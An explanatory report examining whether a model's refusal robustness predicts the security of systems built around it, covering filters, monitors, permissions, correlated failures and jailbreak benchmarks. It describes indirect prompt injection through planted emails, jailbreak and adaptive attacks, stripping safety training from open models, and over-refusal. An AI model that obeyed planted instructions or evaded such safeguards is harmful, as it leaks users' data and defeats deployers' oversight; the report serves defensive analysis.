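# Does a Language Model's Refusal Robustness Predict the Security of the System It Runs In?

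## The model, the safeguards around it, and what "predict" means

A large language model is a program that continues text by producing words likely to follow what it is given. Its developer trains it to answer questions usefully and to decline some requests. Refusal robustness is how reliably a model, on its own, declines harmful or unauthorised requests when someone is trying to make it comply. Most people use a model as part of a chatbot, coding tool or office assistant, where it works alongside filters, monitors and permissions. Filters are classifiers that block a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. Monitors are systems that watch conversations or actions and can stop a task or close an account. Permissions are limits that ordinary software sets on tools, data and destinations. Together with the model's own refusals, these make up the safeguard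 stack. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that research on attacks has mostly measured the model and left out the rest of the stack. People who run, buy or regulate the whole system therefore need to know how useful the model's score is for judging that system's security.

### A request's way through an office assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads email, searches company files and can send messages. A sales manager asks it to find the latest email from the Lyon supplier, look up the contract that email mentions, and send Priya the renewal date. The request goes first to the front end, the software that builds the model's context (all the text the model works from), calls the model and carries out its tool calls. The front end adds a system prompt, which contains the product developer's standing instructions,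 and passes the manager's request to an input filter.

The input filter scores the prompt for harmfulness and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also raises the false positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that the filter wrongly blocks. The filter runs before the model answers, so it can assess only the prompt. If it receives only the newest message, it will miss an intention that the user has spread over several messages, so *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends giving filters the conversation history.

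The model then receives the prompt and may refuse. If it doesn't, an output filter checks what it wrote. An answer can look harmless alone but be harmful as a reply to a particular prompt, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that reads the answer together with its prompt, in batches as the model writes. Running such a filter on everything takes a lot of compute. The paper's solution is to screen all traffic with a lighter classifier, which uses the model's internal activations instead of the text, and to send only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more compute. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that instead saves compute by running the output check only when the prompt had a mid-range harmfulness score. Every request in that design ends in one of four ways: the input filter blocks it, the model refuses it,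 the output filter blocks the answer, or the user gets an answer.

Xin and colleagues write the basic arrangement as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt. An attack on this pipeline counts as a success only if P passes the input filter, the model produces the harmful content, and that content passes the output filter.

For a simple chatbot, that is most of the route. The assistant's route is longer because the model first outputs a tool call rather than an answer. The tool call is a structured request for the front end to search the manager's mailbox, and the front end checks permissions before carrying it out. Microsoft's security documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot, a similar real product, describes two checks that would apply here. Copilot works with the user's own access rights, so it cannot open a document the user cannot open, and it needs a person's approval for actions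 that could send content out, such as sending an email.

A permission check uses the user's identity, the file and the recipient, regardless of how persuasive the surrounding text is. It cannot determine whether the manager really wanted the message sent. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, calls such defences deterministic because they can guarantee that a particular attack fails, even if the model has gone wrong. Filters and refusal training are probabilistic and only make an attack less likely to succeed. The deterministic guarantee covers only what the rule covers, so a rule against outside recipients does not stop a misleading message to Priya. Still, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues for deterministic controls, such as read-only defaults, lists of allowed network destinations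 and transaction limits, wherever somebody can state the security requirement outside the model.

After the search runs, the front end adds the supplier's email to the context and calls the model again. The context now contains a stranger's text as well as the manager's request. The same loop brings in the contract and then sends the message. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) write that many failures of a standalone model end at its output unless a person or another component acts on it, whereas a failure inside an agent can change files, call other services and come back as input to the next step.

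The monitor has access to more information than any other layer, but it often runs last. It can compare the manager's session with last week's or with a colleague's, and detect that six mailboxes received the same odd email. If it runs after the event, though, the message has already been sent.

### Three adversaries

The assistant has to withstand three kinds of adversary, and the system's layers of defense work differently against each. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attackers partly by what they control. An attacker with query access can type into the system, while one with resource control can alter the documents, web pages or other material the system reads.

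A user who wants forbidden help, such as an employee who asks the assistant for working malware, has query access. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. The employee has to get past the input filter, the model's refusals, the output filter and the monitor. Permissions hardly matter, because the harm lies in the text of the answer and the employee needs no tool to read it.

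A third party who plants instructions has resource control, and the attack is called indirect prompt injection. For example, the Lyon supplier's email, or one that looks like it, contains a line telling the assistant to forward the contract to an outside address. The manager's request is innocent, so an input filter must also read the email to catch the attack. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers that examine emails and files when the assistant retrieves them and drop the parts that contain malicious instructions. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), Microsoft's mail protection runs a similar check earlier and stops the message before it reaches a mailbox.

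Such filters may do little against prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the most effective real attacks to social engineering, in which an attacker deceives employees with a plausible story. It argues that recognising such an attack is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. An output filter trained on dangerous content doesn't help much either, since a polite email with a contract attached contains none. The remaining defences are the model's own ability to ignore the planted instructions and continue its task, and the permission check. In OpenAI's framing, an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to an outsider. A confirmation step at the sink can stop the attack even if the model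 has followed the planted instructions.

The third kind of adversary seeks leakage, the disclosure of something the model holds or can reach: its system prompt, other text in its context, private files or training data. This adversary may be a user or an outsider, so the category overlaps with the other two. Which layers help depends on the information sought. If an employee asks for a payroll file they have no right to open, the permission check blocks the request. Access control can't protect the system prompt or memorised training data, because the model already holds them. Only the model's refusal and an output filter that recognises the text can prevent their disclosure.

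OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) traces requests for forbidden content, attempts to reveal private information and prompt injection to the same root cause, which is that the model may follow the wrong instruction. If that is right, a model that resists one adversary should have some advantage against the others. This explanation fits leaks of memorised training data less well, because a model can reproduce a stranger's address while continuing a text, without any conflict of instructions. Even if the failures did share a cause inside the model, the safeguards outside it would still differ as much as before.

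### What an attack success rate measures

Refusal training usually starts with a set of example prompts and answers, most of them ordinary and some pairing a harmful prompt with a refusal. The developer trains the model to give a higher probability to each next word of the example answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes this supervised stage. In the reinforcement learning that often follows, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

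Developers have been changing what the grader rewards. Under the older scheme, the model was rewarded for refusing bad requests and complying with good ones. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, object that this teaches a model to judge apparent intent, so it may refuse an openly malicious question but answer a neutral one that seeks the same facts. They instead give each answer a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and reward the product *h* × *s*. An unsafe answer then earns nothing however helpful it is, while a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can still earn something. Developers also train models to resist planted instructions by ranking the sources that instructions come from. OpenAI ranks the system message first, then the developer, the user and finally tool output, and rewards the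 model for following the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. A model can learn to refuse everything as a shortcut in this sort of training. It would then have perfect refusal robustness but be useless, so a refusal score should be reported with a false positive rate.

Training of this kind changes how likely a model is to refuse a prompt but does not install a rule. The model can refuse a prompt one day and answer the same prompt the next, which makes refusals harder to count.

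The attack success rate is, in ordinary usage, the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates are normally shares of goals. The tester takes a list of things an attacker might want, makes one or more attempts at each, and often counts a goal as met if any attempt succeeds. The number of attempts then matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

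1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *p* = 0.01. One attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and 90 attempts succeed at least once about 60% of the time, although the model is no less robust. The paper adds that the formula need not describe adaptive attacks or sets of requests that differ in difficulty. If a monitor on the office assistant closes an account after ten suspicious attempts, *K* falls to 10 and the chance of at least one success falls from about 60% to just under 10%. No test of the model alone would detect this change, because *p* stays the same.

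The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded is often another model, and it makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues consider two hypothetical systems on which attacks truly succeed for half the goals, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge mistakes failed attacks for successes more often on one system than on the other, the expected measured success rates are 60% and 46% instead of 50% for both.

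Finally, interpreting a rate requires knowing whether the attacks could respond to the defence. Static attacks are fixed in advance. For example, a tester might send the same hundred planted emails to every assistant. Adaptive attacks are revised against the particular defence. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the attacker watches what the defended agent does and rewrites the injection accordingly. Static sets are easy to run and repeat, but they become outdated. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the common practice of testing new defences on old collections of prompts that worked against some earlier model. An attack is also adaptive only with respect to the defence it was revised against, so one tuned for days against a bare model is still static for the filter in front of that model.

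### Ranking, level and marginal effect

Whether a model's score "predicts" the system's security can mean three things. Somebody choosing between models wants to know about **ranking**, which is whether the models' scores put them in the same order as the scores of the systems built on them. A risk assessor who has to put a number on the danger needs to know about **level**, which is whether the system's score can be worked out from the model's. A developer with a budget cares about the **marginal effect**, which is how much system risk falls, if at all, when training improves the model's score.

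The answers can differ. Suppose a tester has 100 planted emails, each telling the office assistant to forward a contract. The company can build the assistant on model A or model B, with the same filter on incoming mail. It can also retrain B in one of two ways. The figures are invented, and for now the assistant may send mail anywhere without confirmation.

| Model | Planted emails the model follows on its own | Of those, how many the filter blocks | Attacks that succeed on the assistant |
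|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| B, retrained one way | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| B, retrained another way | 5 | 5 | 0 |

On its own, A looks three times as robust as B, but the assistant built on B is slightly safer. This could happen if B mostly follows crude injections, which the filter also blocks, while A follows a few that read like ordinary office correspondence, which the filter misses. The ranking of the two assistants depends on which injections each model follows, but a model's score records only how many.

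The model scores do not predict the level of failure in the assistants, since three of the four models score 5 and the assistants built on them fail 4, 3 and 0 times. Level can also fail where ranking holds. A filter that stopped nine-tenths of any model's failures would keep the models in the same order but make every system's failure rate a tenth of its model's. A permission rule that barred the assistant from sending anything outside the company would make the last column zero in every row if the planted emails all named outside addresses, and the model scores would not change.

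The two retrainings of B show the marginal effect. Each cuts the model's failures from 15 to 5, so they would score the same on a benchmark of the model. One removes only failures that the filter was already catching, which makes the hardening redundant for this filter and these emails. The residual attack success, the rate that remains with every safeguard switched on, stays at 3%. The other retraining is complementary to the filter because it removes the three failures that used to get through. Neither could reduce the assistant's residual attack success by more than three percentage points, even though each reduced the model's failure rate by ten. The better score could even mislead the company into dropping a confirmation step that had been stopping most of the attacks the model failed to resist.

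The direct way to measure a marginal effect is to test the whole system twice, with and without the change. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for the Gemini assistant in Gmail, Docs and other office applications, simulating attacks end to end with a given defence on and then off. A developer could compare a newly trained model with the old one in the same way. The result would hold only for that system and those attacks. In the table the hundred emails never change, but an attacker who noticed that the filter was stopping twelve of the fifteen that work on B would drop those twelve and write more like the other three.

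## What theory says about combining a model with other safeguards

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in Normal Tech in 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no test of a model alone could settle whether a system built on it is safe. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email lures the reader to a harmful link or attachment. The email may mention only an urgent deadline and a file to open, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They think much other misuse is similar. Somebody developing a biological weapon would mostly ask ordinary questions about synthetic biology, and a propagandist could ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later.

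This argument would still hold if nobody could jailbreak the model, because the phisher doesn't need a jailbreak. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where the harm would happen, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

Content filters have the same limitation as the model, because both judge only the text. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that such a safeguard must either block legitimate users or let some adversaries through, since the two groups may send the same words. Inferring the context from the text doesn't help much, because an adversary can invent one. The paper proposes checking something harder to fake, such as the user's institutional affiliation.

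Missing context can also make a model refuse people it should help. Forward Future's *The refusal nobody tests for* relays a story that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told in July 2026. Huang said the AI company Hugging Face could not get a closed model to help it investigate a security incident, and used an open one. The story is second-hand, and NVIDIA sells the chips that both kinds of model run on.

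In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that deciding which takes careful judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor's own exceptions are good evidence for this. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so a model needs no context to refuse it. They first listed non-consensual intimate imagery as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person depicted consented. Many developers don't let their models generate any nude images, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider the protection worth the loss. So a model without context can still prevent misuse if society can do without the whole category of output, which is much easier for generated nudes than for emails.

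A law teacher commenting on the essay at Normal Tech adds that people can misuse aircraft and medicines too, yet regulators still care about the properties of both. There is also a practical reason to put some safety into the model, which is that every product built on it then has those refusals, even if the product's builders configure the filters badly or leave them out.

Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse that breaks none of the model's safety rules. A refusal score doesn't count this kind of misuse, such as a politely requested phishing email. They expect their argument to apply less strongly to prompt injection. In a jailbreak or an injection, the model's failure is a step towards the harm, so a refusal score is relevant to predicting the system's security.

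*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers in fields such as aviation assess a product in the setting where it will be used. They start from a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, and trace it back to the faults that could cause it. The paper calls this downstream safety. Developers of general-purpose AI mostly work upstream, testing a model's capabilities and misbehaviour with little reference to any particular use.

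A car industry standard lets engineers assess a part outside any particular vehicle, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. They give the example of an electric motor that a designer might fit to every wheel or only at the rear. Analysing all the possible arrangements is harder than analysing one actual car.

They also note that jailbreak success rates in the tens of percent look very far from the targets in their own field, which may allow at most one unsafe failure in a million operations. They add that whether the jailbreak rates are really unacceptable depends on where the model is used. They would like upstream testing to describe the ways a model can deviate from what its developer intended. An engineer could trace those deviations through a given system, but couldn't do that with a percentage.

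### When users can remove the outer layers

The discussion so far has assumed that whoever deploys the model controls the layers around it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anybody with suitable hardware can run a copy without a filter or monitor. The model's refusals are then the only safeguard, but the refusal score can still fail to predict security because the user can retrain the copy, and the released model's score doesn't apply to a retrained one. AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), an interview with a security researcher, discussed how further training can remove a model's safety training. Nexairi Mentis' *Cleaning AI training data doesn't make it safer* (2026) reported a study which found that the safeguards of Kimi K2.5, a popular open-weight model, could be stripped for under $500.

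This applies only to adversaries who run the model themselves. If a company builds its office assistant on an open-weight model, an outsider who plants instructions in an email can't retrain the model or switch off the company's filter, so the refusal score is as informative about that outsider's attacks as it would be for a closed model.

The developer of a closed model can also monitor how people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to judge an account after hundreds of queries than each query as it arrives. They recommend comparing the risk of releasing a model with the risk from models and tools that already exist. In 2024 they rated the added risk of open models as low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities and substantial for non-consensual intimate imagery. Models have become far more capable since, so the low rating for vulnerability discovery may no longer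 hold.

*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes a July 2026 letter in which 235 companies argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because they too can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. This is a fair reason not to credit a closed system for safeguards around the model that nobody outside the company has tested.

### How two layers fail together

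The rest of the theory concerns systems whose outer layers stay in place. Take an attack at random from a fixed set. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the model fails to refuse it, and *p*₂ the chance that the filter fails to block it. These are the layers' miss rates. The attack succeeds only if both layers miss, and the chance of that is

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The failure correlation, φ, measures how much the two layers fail on the same attacks, and is at most 1. If the failures are independent, φ is 0 and the combined miss rate is the product of the two layers' miss rates.

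The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it is exact however the layers work. If each layer scores 1 when it misses and 0 when it doesn't, the average product of the two scores is the chance that both layers miss. This equals the product of the average scores, *p*₁*p*₂, plus the covariance, which is φ times the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of each score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is that layer's chance of missing.

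Suppose a model and a filter each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks get through both. If the correlation between their failures (φ) is 0.43, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09 = 0.0487, or about 4.9%. The filter then misses 49% of the attacks that get past the model, compared with 10% of all attacks, but it still stops about half of the model's failures. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) points out that a second layer helps whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through.

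Correlation matters more as the layers improve. Two layers that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss 0.01% if they were independent, but about 0.44% at φ = 0.43. About 44 times as many attacks would then succeed, compared with about five times as many when each layer misses 10%.

The miss rates also set limits on joint failure, whatever the correlation:

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂).

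The upper limit holds because every attack that both layers miss also counts toward each layer's own miss rate. The lower limit holds because the share of attacks that at least one layer misses, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − P(both miss), can't exceed 100%.

These limits make a good refusal score more informative than a bad one. If a model fails on 0.5% of a set of attacks, a system containing it can't fail on more than 0.5% of the same attacks, provided the model behaves in the system as it did in the test. If the model fails on 40%, the system's failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 40%, though the minimum is above zero if the filter misses more than 60%. The condition about the model's behavior matters because the front end gives the model new instructions, documents and tools, any of which may change *p*₁.

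Unequal miss rates also limit how high φ can go. If one layer misses 20% and the other misses 5%, φ can't exceed 0.46, which it reaches when the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses. If both layers miss 10%, a φ of 0.46 means that they share only about half of their failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore warn against comparing φ across pairs of safeguards without adjusting for their miss rates.

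They add that the formula describes two layers checking the same input. In a deployed system, one layer may alter the prompt before the next receives it. An attacker may also have one prompt that gets past the model and another that gets past the filter, but none that gets past both. Testing the layers separately would reveal both failures, but not whether the whole system was vulnerable.

### When the weaker model makes the stronger system

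A modest correlation between a model's failures and a filter's is enough to reverse a ranking by much more than the planted emails did. In a hypothetical example, two new models face 1,000 attacks, and an input filter misses 100 of them. Model A fails on 200 attacks, or 20%. The filter catches 95% of those, so 10 attacks succeed, or 1% of the total. Model B fails on only 50, or 5%, but the filter catches just half of those, so 25 succeed, or 2.5%. B's failure rate is a quarter of A's, yet the system built on B fails two and a half times as often as the one built on A. The correlation between the model's failures and the filter's is −0.08 for A and 0.31 for B.

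A system's failure rate is the model's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the filter also fails to catch. B's miss rate is a quarter of A's, but the filter fails to catch ten times as large a share of B's misses.

Such a reversal requires B to fail on some attacks that A refuses. This example must include at least 15 of them, since 25 attacks succeed against B's system and only 10 against A's. If B failed only on attacks that also succeed against A, B's system could not do worse than A's on this set with this filter. A buyer could check whether that is the case from item-by-item results, but not from two percentages. This reasoning may not hold for an output filter, because the two models may write different answers to the same attack and the filter may catch one answer but miss the other.

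The same algebra lets us define the earlier terms, redundant and complementary hardening, exactly, and it adds a third case. If hardening lowers the model's miss rate while the filter and the attacks stay fixed, it is complementary when the system's failure rate also falls, redundant when that rate stays the same, and misleading when it rises. In the invented figures below, the filter always misses 10% of attacks.

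| Hardening | Model's miss rate | Attacks that beat both layers | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | 6% | 0.33 |
| Complementary | 10% | 2% | 0.11 |
| Redundant | 10% | 6% | 0.56 |
| Misleading | 10% | 7% | 0.67 |

Redundant hardening removes only model failures that the filter was already catching. Failures shared by the model and the filter then make up a larger fraction of the model's remaining failures, which raises φ. Misleading hardening has to create new failures. In the table, at least 1% of attacks must fail against the old system but beat the retrained one. This can happen because retraining changes the model's responses to many prompts at once, including some it used to refuse.

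If the model's and the filter's failures are independent before and after retraining, the system's miss rate falls by the drop in the model's miss rate multiplied by *p*₂, the filter's miss rate. With a filter that misses 10%, cutting the model's miss rate by ten percentage points lowers the system's by one point. A large, real improvement on a benchmark may therefore be hard to detect in the finished product. Redundant hardening can still be worthwhile because it protects the system if the filter breaks or somebody turns it off.

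A better score can also lead the people who run a system to make it less secure. Suppose a model's miss rate falls from 20% to 10%, and the company responds by loosening its filter to annoy fewer users, so that the filter misses 15% of attacks instead of 5%. If the failures are independent, the system's failure rate rises from 1% to 1.5%.

Adding a second safeguard can also increase false positives, which create pressure to loosen filters. Two layers that each wrongly block 5% of legitimate requests will together block 9.75% if their mistakes are independent, but 5% if they make the same mistakes. So the ideal pair of safeguards would miss different attacks but wrongly block the same legitimate requests.

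### Many attempts at the same target

These figures are for a single attempt. Over *k* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is now the chance of beating the whole stack once. An attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success against two 10% layers if the layers are independent (*p* = 1%), but only 14 if φ = 0.43.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a filter always gives the same text the same score, resending a blocked prompt will never get it through. Some goals are also harder to achieve than others. Suppose *p* is 2% for half of an attacker's goals and zero for the rest. The average is 1%, so the formula predicts that an attacker who makes 90 attempts at each goal will achieve 60% of them. The true figure is 42%, and more attempts could never raise it above 50%, because half the goals are impossible to achieve.

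The formula overstates the danger in both those cases, but understates it when attackers learn. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, point out that intruders who find a hole may exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it. The chance that an attempt succeeds may be tiny for the first thousand attempts, then close to 100% for the next thousand.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure carries a probability *d* that a monitor will close the account, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). With *p* at 1% and *d* at 10%, that is about 9%, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. With *p* at 4.9%, it is 34%. The calculation assumes that the attacker can't simply open another account. The result supports the thesis in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025) that detection is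 more important than prevention, at least for harms that take many attempts.

### Why separately built safeguards fail together

The idea that independent effort produces independent failures has a long history in software engineering. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification. The versions run in parallel and the system follows the majority, so two correct versions can outvote a faulty one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are trying the method again now that language models have made it easy to write many versions.

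Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* is the best-known test of the idea. The researchers had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

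Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126. On two cases, eight failed at once. Some programmers at different universities had made the same mistakes. For example, the specification required a check for whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero.

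Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed what they did. They rejected the assumption that versions fail independently only for the one problem they studied, and wrote that the method might still work but could be less reliable than calculations assuming independence suggest.

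Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may tend to remove the faults peculiar to one program and leave the shared ones. Something similar could happen when safeguards are combined. If a developer trains the model and the filter on the same public jailbreaks, each will learn to stop those, and most attacks that still get past either one will be ones that were not in the training data.

Failures can coincide even without shared training data. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that this happens if some inputs are harder than others, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* also explains the idea.

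Suppose nine-tenths of attacks are easy and the rest are hard, and two layers each miss 4% of the easy attacks and 64% of the hard ones. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if their failures are independent within each group, both layers miss 0.9 × 0.04² + 0.1 × 0.64² = 4.2% of attacks, not the 1% found by multiplying their overall miss rates. The failure correlation is 0.36, although neither layer influences the other.

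The remedy is to combine layers that tend to miss different attacks. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to software versions developed by different methods, and showed that such diversity lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. In the example above, suppose each layer still misses 64% of the tenth of attacks that are hardest for it, but the two tenths don't overlap. Then only 0.64% of attacks get past both layers, which is fewer than if the layers failed independently.

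Littlewood and Strigini apply this reasoning to security, using intrusion detection systems as an example. They conclude that the two best detectors need not make the best pair, because the pair's performance also depends on how similar their weaknesses are. They answer the common objection that an attacker who can beat one defence can beat two by pointing out that the extra work depends on how the attacker gets in. Adding servers makes the attacker do more work if each has its own strong password, but adds almost nothing if they all share a defect that opens a back door.

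They also recommend measuring detectors by type of attack, because averages can hide differences between types. Suppose half of a set of attacks on an office assistant seek dangerous text and half try to send files outside the company. The model fails on 10% of each type. A permission rule blocks every outside transmission but has no effect on text. Overall, the model misses 10% of attacks, the rule misses 50%, and both miss 5%, so φ is exactly zero even though the rule stops all of one type and none of the other. Improving the model's resistance to the file-sending attacks would not make this system any safer, because the rule already blocks them. But each additional request for dangerous text that the model refused would mean one fewer successful attack on the system.

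A filter made from a language model is likely to be more similar to the model it protects than a permission rule is. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, and that a safeguard adapted from the same underlying model may inherit that model's weaknesses. Their field addresses this by combining diverse layers with some components that are highly reliable on their own.

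*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) raises the same concern about methods for making AI systems behave as intended. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures were perfectly correlated, they would all fail together 10% of the time. Even if a shared weakness made all ten fail in only 1% of cases, the joint failure rate would be at least 1%.

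Dung and Mai check seven alignment techniques, such as training on human feedback, against seven ways a technique might fail. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failure modes, though with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring, so it doesn't establish how often a filter and a model fail together. But one of the failure modes, an unwillingness to accept the drawbacks of safety measures, could plausibly affect both. For example, a developer whose users complain about refusals has a reason to make the model and the filter less strict at the same time.

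They also argue that research should often favour a technique that fails in different conditions from the others over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions. With a fixed budget, that may mean adding a mediocre but different safeguard instead of further improving the model's refusals.

This theory does not give the value of φ for a particular stack, and measuring it is hard when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. Measurement is already difficult at much higher failure rates. To be 95% confident that two layers jointly miss no more than 0.01% of attacks, a tester would need to run about 30,000 attacks, none of which succeeded. Those attacks would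 also have to resemble the ones the system will face. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, stress that a program's reliability always depends on the environment in which it is used, and in security the attackers choose much of that environment.

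## What jailbreak and leakage benchmarks of models measure

The theory assumes the model's miss rate, *p*₁, is known, but in practice someone has to measure it. They usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tests that can be run on many models. If small changes to the test give the same model a very different score, that score is weak evidence for a prediction about a whole system.

Early jailbreaks were single prompts that people wrote by hand. Two benchmarks from 2024, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, standardised testing with fixed lists of harmful requests and an automated judge that passes or fails each answer (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, 2026). JailbreakBench has 100 requests on subjects such as malware, fraud and harassment. StrongREJECT, also from 2024, grades how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, because a jailbroken model may agree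 to help and then write nothing useful.

Fixed lists of prompts did not make published scores comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study in which one jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model and another on 31%. The first method produced 392 answers to choose from for each request, while the second produced only one. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts to a smaller Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that made its word choice more random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer was judged harmful. That is close to the 88% scored by the best jailbreak in the study that supplied the prompts, though that study used a different judge. Some of the prompts were hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did so.

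Benchmarks also become outdated. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that researchers kept using some intrusion detection datasets for over a decade, although these were obsolete within two years. Their paper is about agents that do security work, but a list of jailbreaks also becomes outdated once developers have trained on it. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit quite different weaknesses and so need different defences.

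### Harmful answers behind an observed refusal

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Many tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. Products often pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time.

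Kapoor and colleagues measured how much probability a model gives to harmful answers even when it refuses. Starting from each prompt, their program extended every branch with at most the two most likely next tokens, for eight tokens, which gave up to 256 openings of an answer. Another model judged which openings were harmful, and the program added up their probabilities. If the judge is right, the total is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful opening, because the program drops the less likely branches. They tested four small open-weight models on the 100 JailbreakBench requests, first unaltered and then rewritten with 18 known jailbreak templates.

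| Model | Harmful answers under greedy decoding, no jailbreak | Harmful probability, no jailbreak | Requests that at least one template jailbroke | Highest harmful probability with templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |

All four models have a perfect score in the first column. But if a request had a 0.211 probability of producing a harmful answer and a user sent it ten times to a product that samples its answers, at least one answer would be harmful about 91% of the time, compared with 2% at a probability of 0.002. An output filter behind Mistral would have to catch far more harmful answers than one behind Llama, and the usual score would not show this difference.

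The hidden probability doesn't rank models dependably either. Mistral has by far the most before any jailbreak, but less than either Qwen model once the templates are applied. The measure works better on the prompts an attacker would really use. For 540 combinations of request and template, Kapoor and colleagues drew 100 full answers from each model and had a separate classifier mark them. Combinations with more harmful probability tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations from 0.53 to 0.73 depending on the model (1 would mean the same order). But eight tokens is only a few words, and the method needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't readily apply it to a closed model that withholds them.

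### New names for the same threat

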